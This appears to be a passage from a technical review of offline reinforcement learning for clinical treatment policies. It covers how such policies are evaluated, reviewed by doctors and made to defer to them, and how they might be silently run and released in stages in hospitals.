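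The patient's notes made the recommendation look worse. She was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors were gently removing fluid, while the policy recommended adding more. In two of the five simulations she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, and in most she left while still on them. Doctors would normally wean a patient off vasopressors and watch her before discharge.

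Another patient had died of lung cancer and pneumonia. In all five of his simulations he survived for at least 90 days with little fluid and few vasopressors. The clinician judged that this treatment could not have saved him.

Two patients are too few to judge a model by, so Ji and colleagues looked for the same problems in the whole dataset. When simulations ended with discharge and survival, 53 percent of patients were still on vasopressors, compared with 5 percent in the training records. In the 100 states where doctors had most rarely taken the action the policy recommended, that action appeared in an average of 6.4 records, while the most common action appeared in 154.5. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87.

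They also traced the early discharges to how the data had been prepared. The record stopped after 20 four-hour steps, and the researchers who built the original policy had coded every remaining patient as discharged at that point. The model did not track which step a patient was on, so it spread these artificial discharges over the whole stay. In the model, even a critically ill patient who had just arrived had some chance of being discharged within hours.

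When a learner changes only one decision, a reviewer can read the real courses of patients who received the proposed treatment, so simulated courses are unnecessary. Simulation is more useful when a policy combines changes that no recorded patient received together, as in the plan for states F and G.

### Estimates that depend on a few records

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, choose what to show a doctor by asking how much each record matters. A transition is one recorded step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Its influence is the relative change in the policy's estimated value when the evaluator removes it:

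influence = | v̂(without the record) − v̂ | / | v̂ |

The evaluator flags records whose influence on the estimate is above 5 percent. If there are none, the estimate is at least stable. Otherwise, a doctor judges whether each flagged record shows a typical response to treatment. If a record looks wrong, the evaluator can remove it and recalculate, limit the result to patients whose estimates do not depend on it, or declare the estimate unreliable. No doctor is needed when an influential record leads to a state where no similar patient received the treatment that the new policy recommends, because the data then cannot support an estimate.

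The researchers tried this on 346 intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The policy under evaluation gave each patient the most common treatment among 50 similar cases. Of 6,863 transitions, six exceeded the 5 percent limit on influence, including one at 29 percent, in which a patient's recorded blood pressure dropped suddenly but nobody treated it. An intensive-care specialist saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, and concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, harmless dip. After the researchers replaced the reading with the last normal value, the transition was no longer influential. Another flagged patient seemed to have deteriorated without prompt treatment, which the specialist attributed to a wrong time stamp.

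Errors like the false low reading could also contribute to the "no treatment" recommendations in regions 17 and 18, because a patient whose pressure was never really low would go untreated and do well. Zhang and colleagues do not report checking for this, but a reviewer could check by reading the charts of the untreated survivors.

However, influence does not reliably detect a lucky streak. In state D, removing one of the three patients on the other treatment leaves two recoveries out of two, so the estimated recovery rate is still 100 percent. The choice of estimator also affects which records are flagged, as Gottesman and colleagues found in a cancer simulation. For a policy that gives everyone in the running table the other treatment, each of the three patients has an influence of 5.2 percent under ordinary importance sampling, just above the limit, but 1.6 percent under weighted importance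 sampling. A reviewer should therefore see the number of records as well as their influence.

### Describing current practice

To judge a change, a reviewer also needs to know what doctors do now. The Chalmers thesis *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) describes current practice with a small number of real patient histories. A neural network learns which recorded cases best represent the situations doctors face, and predicts what doctors would decide for a new patient from the most similar of those cases. With ten such cases for sepsis, a doctor can compare the new policy with current practice on ten cases instead of thousands.

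In one of the ten cases, the AI Clinician used vasopressors much more aggressively than doctors did. The policy's estimated value can also be split among the cases, and the part for this case was especially uncertain. Using only a few cases can distort the estimated treatment probabilities, so Matsson recommends fitting a more accurate model to calculate weights and using the cases mainly for inspection.

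*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) goes further and builds new policies from a readable model of current practice. It uses decision trees, which sort patients into groups by a series of simple questions, to predict what doctors will do. For rheumatoid arthritis, one tree predicts whether a patient will switch treatment and another predicts which treatment comes next. The simplest new policy gives every patient the most common treatment in their group. Other versions keep the two or three most common treatments, or choose the one among them with the best recorded outcomes.

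For arthritis, the simplest policy lowered estimated disease activity by 1.8 points compared with current practice, on an index where 10 separates low from moderate activity. Its effective sample size was 406 out of 779, while those of four reinforcement-learning policies were between 3 and 7. For sepsis, a policy that chose treatments at random had the highest estimated value, with an estimated survival of 99 percent compared with the doctors' 86 percent, but the effective sample size for that estimate was 1.6.

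Like the Bayesian method ESRL, the simplest policy overrides every doctor in the minority instead of deferring. In state A, where the usual treatment is the most common, it would withdraw the other treatment from 200 patients and lose an estimated 30 recoveries. The version that considers outcomes has the opposite problem: with two treatments to choose from, it gives everyone in state D the one with only three records. It is safer to use the trees to describe current practice alongside each proposed change.

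### A review sheet for one change

These methods suggest what a reviewer should see about each change. For state A, the sheet could look like this:

| Item | Entry for state A |
|---|---|
| Who is affected | 600 of 1,803 patients, of whom 400 would switch |
| What doctors do now | Usual treatment for 67%, other treatment for 33% |
| Proposed change | Other treatment for everyone |
| Records | 200 patients on the other treatment, 400 on the usual one |
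| Estimated gain | 15 points for those who switch (95% interval 7 to 23), or 60 recoveries (29 to 91) |
| Effect of one record | Removing any one patient moves the 15-point gain by at most 0.4 points |
| What usually follows | No later treatment decision; 75% recover on the other treatment, 60% on the usual one |
| Cases that went badly | 50 patients on the other treatment, 160 on the usual one |
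| Reviewer's answer | Approve, defer, or return with a question |

If the learner searched several states to find the change, the sheet should also give the corrected lower bound, which for A was about 6 points. For a state with later decisions, "what usually follows" would list the next states and treatments, including, for example, the shares of patients in F who move to G and H after fluids.

Reading only the cases that went badly on the proposed treatment can mislead a reviewer. Suppose that doctors in A had given that treatment mostly to sturdy patients, as in the earlier example of confounding. Of the 50 patients who did badly on it, 14 would be frail, which might look like evidence that the treatment harms frail people. The real problem is that the two treatments went to different kinds of patients, which the reviewer can see by comparing random charts from both. In 20 charts from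 each, one would expect about 2 frail patients on the proposed treatment and 10 on the usual one. This comparison works only if the notes mention frailty.

Experts should review the learner's final policy before the final statistical test, and they should see only the development records. If a policy with two changes passes the test and a reviewer then rejects one, nobody has tested the remaining change by itself. Rejecting the change before the test avoids this problem. Reviewers can also reject changes after the test if each change is tested separately, with a correction for the number of tests.

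### What reviewers can and cannot catch

Reviewers are good at finding variables missing from the model. Ji and colleagues noticed that their model had no information about one patient's recent heart surgery or another's lung cancer. Zhang and colleagues examined three examples in which the policy's choice differed from the doctor's, and thought two of the patients were probably being intubated, which requires sedation and often lowers blood pressure. Their list of features includes neither intubation nor sedation.

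Checking the changes can also reveal that the reward is wrong. In region 2, comparing the three policies showed that one of them would raise blood pressure in patients who otherwise seemed well. The patient with lung cancer later received only comfort care, whose goal a reward for survival cannot represent.

Groups that mix different kinds of patients are harder to detect from averages, but a reviewer can check whether the individual patients all need the same treatment. If some patients in region 6 have fluid in their lungs and others do not, the learner should split the region or defer there.

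Experts can also write down dangerous situations once and let a program check every recommendation against them. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four clinical hazards for its safety assessment of the AI Clinician. A rule against leaving very low blood pressure untreated, for instance, would flag regions 17 and 18 without relying on a reviewer to notice them.

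Reviewers cannot judge small average effects from experience. Suppose a doctor has treated 20 patients with each treatment in state C, where the true recovery rates are 50 and 51 percent. The doctor has about a 41 percent chance of having seen more recoveries on the worse treatment. Even in A, where the difference is 15 points, about one doctor in five would have seen the better treatment do no better than the other. A reviewer who rejects the change in A because it contradicts personal experience is relying on much weaker evidence than the record provides.

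A plausible explanation also doesn't show that a change is right. Zhang and colleagues could explain why the policy withheld treatment from patients who were barely ill and from those who were almost beyond help. The PROP-RL team could also explain why doctors had withheld diuretics in the two diverging states. Reviewers could make such explanations less tempting by writing down what they would do for a group of patients, and why, before seeing the recommendation.

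### How often doctors catch bad advice

Two studies have put intensive-care doctors in realistic simulations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and vasopressors for the next hour. The experiment included both safe and unsafe AI advice. Other doctors tried the cases beforehand and agreed with 93 percent of the safe and unsafe labels. That figure measures how clear the cases were, not how often doctors in the experiment rejected bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) tested 38 doctors, about half with more than five years of experience, in a physical simulation.

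Evidence from medical diagnosis is discouraging about how well experts catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and very experienced ones 45.5 percent. When it was right, all three groups were correct about 80 percent of the time.

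Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. It also reports that people rely more on a system when its output is hard to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations. A review sheet is a kind of explanation, so a neat one could make a bad change more convincing.

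These rates may not carry over to a review of treatment changes. The radiologists judged one image after another, whereas a committee could spend an hour on each change and look up patients' charts. But a wrong treatment policy may look sensible in every chart, so it could be harder to catch than a wrong rating that is visible in the image. Neither these experiments nor the studies by Sharma, Zhang, Ji and Gottesman and their colleagues tested whether doctors who review a short list of policy changes in advance reject the bad ones. The claim that deferral makes a policy safer because experts can check the remaining changes is therefore plausible but untested in this work.

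A hospital could test its reviewers by adding deliberately bad changes to the list. A bad change might swap the recovery rates of two treatments, rest on three patients who happened to do well, or combine groups that need different care. The reviewers would know that the list contained bad changes, but not which ones they were. Ten would be enough to expose a careless review but too few to certify a good one, because reviewers who caught all ten could still have a true detection rate as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

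## Running a policy that defers, and learning from it

When a hospital uses a policy that defers, a patient's treatment may pass back and forth between the policy and the doctors. A doctor's decision in the morning affects the patient's condition when the policy is used in the evening, so whether the policy should defer now depends partly on whether it will defer later.

### Deferring now or later

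For example, suppose a patient needs one decision in the morning and another in the evening, by which time the patient is either stable or critical:

| | Policy decides | Doctor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Morning: chance of being stable by evening | 60% | 80% |
| Evening, stable patient: chance of recovery | 90% | 88% |
| Evening, critical patient: chance of recovery | 30% | 60% |

A deferral has to raise the recovery rate by more than 8 percentage points to justify the doctor's time. In the evening, the policy should therefore treat stable patients itself and defer on critical ones. If it does, 78 percent of patients recover when the policy makes the morning decision and 84 percent when a doctor does. The gain of 6 points is too small, so the policy should make the morning decision itself. If it could not defer in the evening, the two rates would be 66 and 78 percent, and the gain of 12 points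 would justify deferring in the morning. The option to defer in the evening therefore halves the gain from deferring in the morning.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, build this comparison into a method called Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD). It starts with a fixed policy, which may come from other hospitals and which regulators may not allow this one to retrain, and with records of how the hospital's own doctors treat patients. In a given state at a given time, it defers if

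P( V(policy now) < V(doctor now) − c ) > τ

Both values assume that the deferral rule applies at every later step. The cost c is the gain that a deferral has to exceed, and τ is the highest acceptable probability that it would exceed it. The method works as follows:

1. For each time step, use the records to estimate a probability distribution over models of how patients respond to treatment.
2. Draw 200 models from these distributions.
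3. At the last time step, calculate both values for every state in every model, and defer where the doctor wins by more than c in more than a share τ of the models.
4. Move back one step and repeat, using the rule already found for all later steps.

As printed, the equations leave out the penalty for later deferrals, which can change which option scores higher. If c were 7 points in the example, acting in the morning would score 78 and deferring would score 77. But acting leaves twice as many patients critical, so it leads to more deferrals in the evening. With the penalty for evening deferrals included, deferring scores 75.6 and acting scores 75.2.

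### Results with simulated experts

Joshi and colleagues tested SLTD on an invented problem, a diabetes simulator and two problems based on the records of 32,960 people with HIV. The scores are total rewards, so they are comparable only within a row:

| Test | Fixed policy alone | Expert alone | SLTD | Steps deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented problem | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
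| HIV, first test | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, second test | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

SLTD scored higher than the expert alone in every test, although in the first HIV test the difference is within the margin of error. In the invented problem, the gain came from deferring before the harm occurred. One of the problem's eight states loses 5 points, while the others earn 1, and the fixed policy makes bad choices in three states that come before the harmful one. SLTD deferred in those three states. A version based only on the immediate reward deferred after the harm had happened. With the settings that gave it the best score, it deferred at every step and so did no better than the expert.

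Each test used a substitute for a human clinician. The diabetes test used another learned policy, and the HIV tests used a course of treatment from medical guidelines or from doctors working with the team. The HIV scores come from a model fitted to the records, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that errors in that model could bias the scores.

### Uncertainty and changing conditions

Drawing many models matters most when the data allow the models to disagree. With one model instead of 200, SLTD's scores hardly changed in the invented problem and the simulator, but in the first HIV test its score fell from 14.8 to 9.3, well below the expert's.

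SLTD can also tell the doctor why an outcome is uncertain, by splitting its variance into two parts:

Var(outcome) = E[ Var(outcome | model) ] + Var( E[outcome | model] )

The first part is the randomness that would remain if the hospital knew the correct model. The second comes from disagreement between the models, which more data would reduce. In one simulated course of treatment from the invented problem and one from the diabetes simulator, the second part was only about 1 percent of the total. But a small share does not prove that the data are sufficient. In state D of the running table, only three patients have received the other treatment, yet with a uniform prior the second part is only 17 percent of the total for the next patient who receives it. The share is small because whether one patient recovers is mostly chance, even when the recovery rate is known.

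The choice of τ sets how strong the evidence against the fixed policy must be before SLTD defers to the doctor. At τ = 0.2, the setting in two of the four tests, the fixed policy acts unless there is at least a 20 percent chance that the doctor would do better by more than c. With the same uniform prior, three recoveries would be enough for the Bayesian method ESRL to approve the other treatment in D, and for SLTD to let through a fixed policy that prescribed it to everyone there. SLTD protects patients from a policy that looks bad in the local records, but it can let a bad policy act if a few patients happened to recover.

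Because SLTD estimates a separate model for each time step, it can handle conditions that change during treatment. In the diabetes test, each simulated patient's body gradually changed over 24 hours to respond like another patient's. A version that assumed constant conditions deferred at every step and only matched the expert. The separate models need more data, since 200 records spread over 15 steps leave about 13 for each. They also assume that the change follows the same timetable in every patient. If the hospital adopts a new drug next year, the old records will not contain its effects.

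### People who know that a program is involved

SLTD and DPRL both assume that after a deferral the experts act exactly as they did in the recorded data. Joshi and colleagues say SLTD can allow for some deviation, but leave large deviations to future work.

Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*. Their system trains the machine's policy together with a triage rule that decides at each step whether a person or the machine acts, so the machine can specialize in the situations it will face. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* shows that for single predictions, too, a model trained to handle every case may not be the best one to use when people handle some of them.

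Training has two stages. The first uses records of people working alone. In the second, the person and the machine work together, and the system keeps learning from the results. If being handed control makes people act differently, the system learns this in the second stage.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the system in a simulated car on a three-lane road, where the penalty was 2 for hitting grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for another car. In the first scenario, the simulated driver ignored cars and the machine ignored grass. Together they did better than either alone, with the machine in control about 45 percent of the time. The second scenario added a penalty of 1 for each step under machine control, to represent a driver who wants to stay in charge, and the machine's time in control fell to about 25 percent.

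In the third scenario, the driver failed to notice cars when taking over, and the machine could not recognize stones. A comparison system, whose machine policy stayed fixed after the first stage, handed control to the driver to avoid a stone, and the driver steered into a car. The full system learned to keep control in that situation. The two systems did about equally well in the first two scenarios, where the driver's behaviour did not change.

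In the third scenario, the second stage took 200,000 simulated drives, and the system had to go through bad handovers to learn from them. No hospital could train a system that way. The simulated driver also lapsed in the same way every time, whereas doctors may become less attentive over months, or more attentive after an accident. Straitouri and colleagues call for experiments in real applications.

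### When deferral makes staff less careful

Suppose a hospital adopts the change in state A and defers in B, C and D. Staff start to read "defer" as a sign that nothing about the patient needs special attention. They check less often, and the recovery rate in the deferred states falls by 5 points:

| Patients | Before | Expected | With less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (600) | 390 (65.0%) | 450 (75.0%) | 450 (75.0%) |
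| B, C and D (1,203) | 668 (55.5%) | 668 (55.5%) | 608 (50.5%) |
| All (1,803) | 1,058 (58.7%) | 1,118 (62.0%) | 1,058 (58.7%) |

The loss cancels the whole gain, so a hospital that monitored only the overall rate would conclude that the policy had no effect. One that monitored only the patients whose treatment changed would report a success. A hospital has to follow the deferred patients separately to find the problem.

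It also needs a comparison group, since a bad flu season could lower recovery rates too. Some wards could provide one by working without the system for a time. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in recovery from 55.5 to 50.5 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, would require about 1,560 deferred patients in each group. Changes in what doctors do can show up much sooner. If the share of patients in C on the usual treatment rose from 50 to 65 percent, about 170 patients in each group would be enough. The hospital could also track how often doctors order tests after a deferral and how long they take to act.

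When doctors become less attentive, the cases in which the policy should defer change. In B, a treatment known to cure 68 percent of patients is worse than deferring when doctors cure 70.5 percent, but better when they cure 65.5 percent. Retraining on the new records would then reduce deferral, although restoring the doctors' attention might be the better remedy. Retraining would also make safe policy improvement easier, because the current policy has become worse. The hospital should therefore keep the recovery rates from before the system arrived as a second standard.

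### Why deferring can preserve ignorance

When a learner defers, the hospital records only the outcome of the treatment the doctor chose. In D, doctors gave the other treatment to 3 of 203 patients. If they continue at that rate, about 3,200 more patients will pass through D before 50 have received it. If they take the deferral as a reason to stay with the usual treatment, the count will remain at 3 and the learner will defer in D forever, even if the other treatment would save many of those patients.

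The change in A creates the opposite gap, because once every patient in A gets the other treatment, the hospital collects no new data on the usual one. If better nursing later made the usual treatment superior, the hospital could not tell from its records.

"Knows what it knows" learning avoids this trap because the learner gets an answer whenever it abstains. In *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), the learner receives a series of questions, which may be chosen adversarially. It must either answer to within an error ε or reply "I don't know", after which it observes the true answer or a noisy version of it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer it gives must be within ε. The number of times it replies "I don't know" must stay below a fixed limit.

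One of their examples is a bar with one customer who starts fights and another who always prevents them. Given the list of customers present, the learner has to predict whether there will be a fight. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner answers when all the remaining pairs lead to the same prediction. Otherwise it says "I don't know", sees what happens and rules out at least one pair, so it can do this at most 89 times. This limit is guaranteed only if the true explanation is among those the learner considers.

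For an unknown probability, such as a recovery rate, the limit is

(1 / 2ε²) · log(2/δ)

A learner would need about 185 results to estimate the other treatment's recovery rate in D to within 10 points with 95 percent confidence. If each "I don't know" led to a patient receiving that treatment, 185 such replies would be enough. But after a deferral the doctor chooses the treatment, and at the rate the doctor now chooses the other one, 185 results would take about 12,500 patients. The limit on "I don't know" replies therefore does not apply to deferrals.

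### Trying several safe policies at once

Using more than one policy can widen the record. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, start from a weakness in the repeated version of High Confidence Policy Improvement, which uses one accepted policy at a time to collect the next batch of data. Importance sampling then gives precise estimates for policies similar to that one and noisy estimates for the rest. Similar policies are therefore more likely to pass the next test, and the search can get stuck among policies close to the first.

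The method trains one candidate on all the training data and others on random resamples. It tests each candidate on separate data, and every candidate that passes then collects an equal share of the next batch of data. If none passes, the policies already in use continue.

For example, suppose that data from the first policy give variances of 1 and 9 for the estimated values of two future candidates, and data from the second policy give 9 and 1. Collecting half a batch from each policy gives both estimates a variance of 5. The average variance is unchanged, but both candidates now have a similar chance of passing. Cohen and colleagues prove that equal shares are best in the worst case, when nobody yet knows which candidates will need testing.

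In a simulated 4-by-4 grid, the method reached an average return of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for a learner that used one policy at a time. It found an optimal policy in all 50 runs, while the other learner failed in five, and it took 16 rounds on average instead of 22. Fewer than 5 percent of the policies it accepted were unsafe. The gains were smaller in two standard control problems. The method helps less when all safe policies are similar, as they are when the learner defers nearly everywhere.

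Cohen and colleagues define safety by a policy's average performance, which allows gains in one group to offset losses from experiments in another. In the running table, the corrected lower bound for the change in A was 25 extra recoveries. A policy could make that change and also give the other treatment to 20 randomly chosen patients in D who would otherwise get the usual one. Even if the treatment cured none of them, the expected loss would be 8 recoveries, so the policy would still be better than current practice. Three such rounds would bring the count in D above 50. But the patients in D would bear the risk while those in A benefited, so the experiment would still need the consent of the patients in D, even if the policy passed a test of average performance.

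### Small trials in deferred states

A trial addresses this by randomly assigning treatments to eligible patients in a deferred state who agree to take part. The trial excludes patients whose doctor sees a reason to choose a particular treatment. Random assignment also removes confounding, which collecting more ordinary records would not do, and the hospital knows the exact treatment probabilities for any later off-policy evaluation.

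The learner's reason for deferring helps to decide where a trial is worthwhile. With an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the required sizes are:

| State | Difference to detect | Patients per treatment |
|---|---|---|
| B | 70% against 80% | 290 |
| C | 50% against 51% | 39,000 |
| D | 40% against 60% | 95 |

A trial in state D could finish with about as many patients as the record contains for that state. A learner that outputs only "defer" does not distinguish D from C, so it should also report whether there was too little data or the treatments were too similar.

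### Silent running and staged release

Before showing doctors any recommendations, a hospital can run the policy silently. The software receives live data and records what it would have recommended, while doctors treat patients as usual. Patients face no risk from the policy, and the hospital can find faults that don't show up in old records.

Silent running would show whether the policy's inputs are available when it needs them. PROP-RL, the diuretic policy in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, divides most of a hospital stay into 24-hour windows that start at 6 a.m., because most doctors make their rounds soon afterwards. It assumes that doctors base each day's treatment on the patient's state in the previous window. The finished record contains all the measurements for that window, but at 6 a.m. on a real ward, a laboratory result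 may still be missing. Silent running would also show whether the policy defers as often as it did in the old data.

Silent running also provides a fresh test of the proposed changes. If doctors in A still give the other treatment to a third of their patients, 600 new patients would supply about 200 new results for it, but hardly any for D. Silent running also cannot measure how doctors respond to advice, since they do not receive any.

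A staged release can start to answer that question. The hospital might begin with the change in A on a few wards, leave the final decision to the doctor, and choose at random which wards start first. It should record each recommendation, the doctor's decision and the result, including for patients on whom the policy defers. If every doctor followed the advice, detecting a rise in recovery from 65 to 75 percent would take about 330 patients with the advice and 330 without. If only half of the patients who should switch did so, the rise would be 5 points and each group would need about 1,370. Randomizing whole wards increases these numbers because patients on the same ward tend to have similar results. The hospital should also decide in advance which results would lead it to expand or end the release.

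Silent trials of reinforcement-learning treatment policies appear to be rare. A basic PubMed search finds none from 2025 or 2026, although it could miss one. PROP-RL's evaluation in October 2025 was retrospective. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (2026) describes its policy for herbal prescriptions as a source of hypotheses and calls for randomized or pragmatic studies before routine use. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* (2025) states that doctors are not using its system for real decisions and should not yet.

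Two other projects have come closer to practical use. *Enhancing Treatment Decisions for Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2025) offers its policy to oncologists in a free web application for experimental use. The application could produce evidence about the policy only if someone recorded what each oncologist saw, what they prescribed and how the patient fared.

*Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (2026) reports a pilot in which a program adjusted patients' pelvic-floor training. For safety, the researchers rewarded the program for completed exercises, steady participation and avoiding abrupt changes. They kept clinical results, such as episodes of leakage, for a separate analysis afterwards, so the program could learn to keep patients exercising without learning whether the exercises worked.
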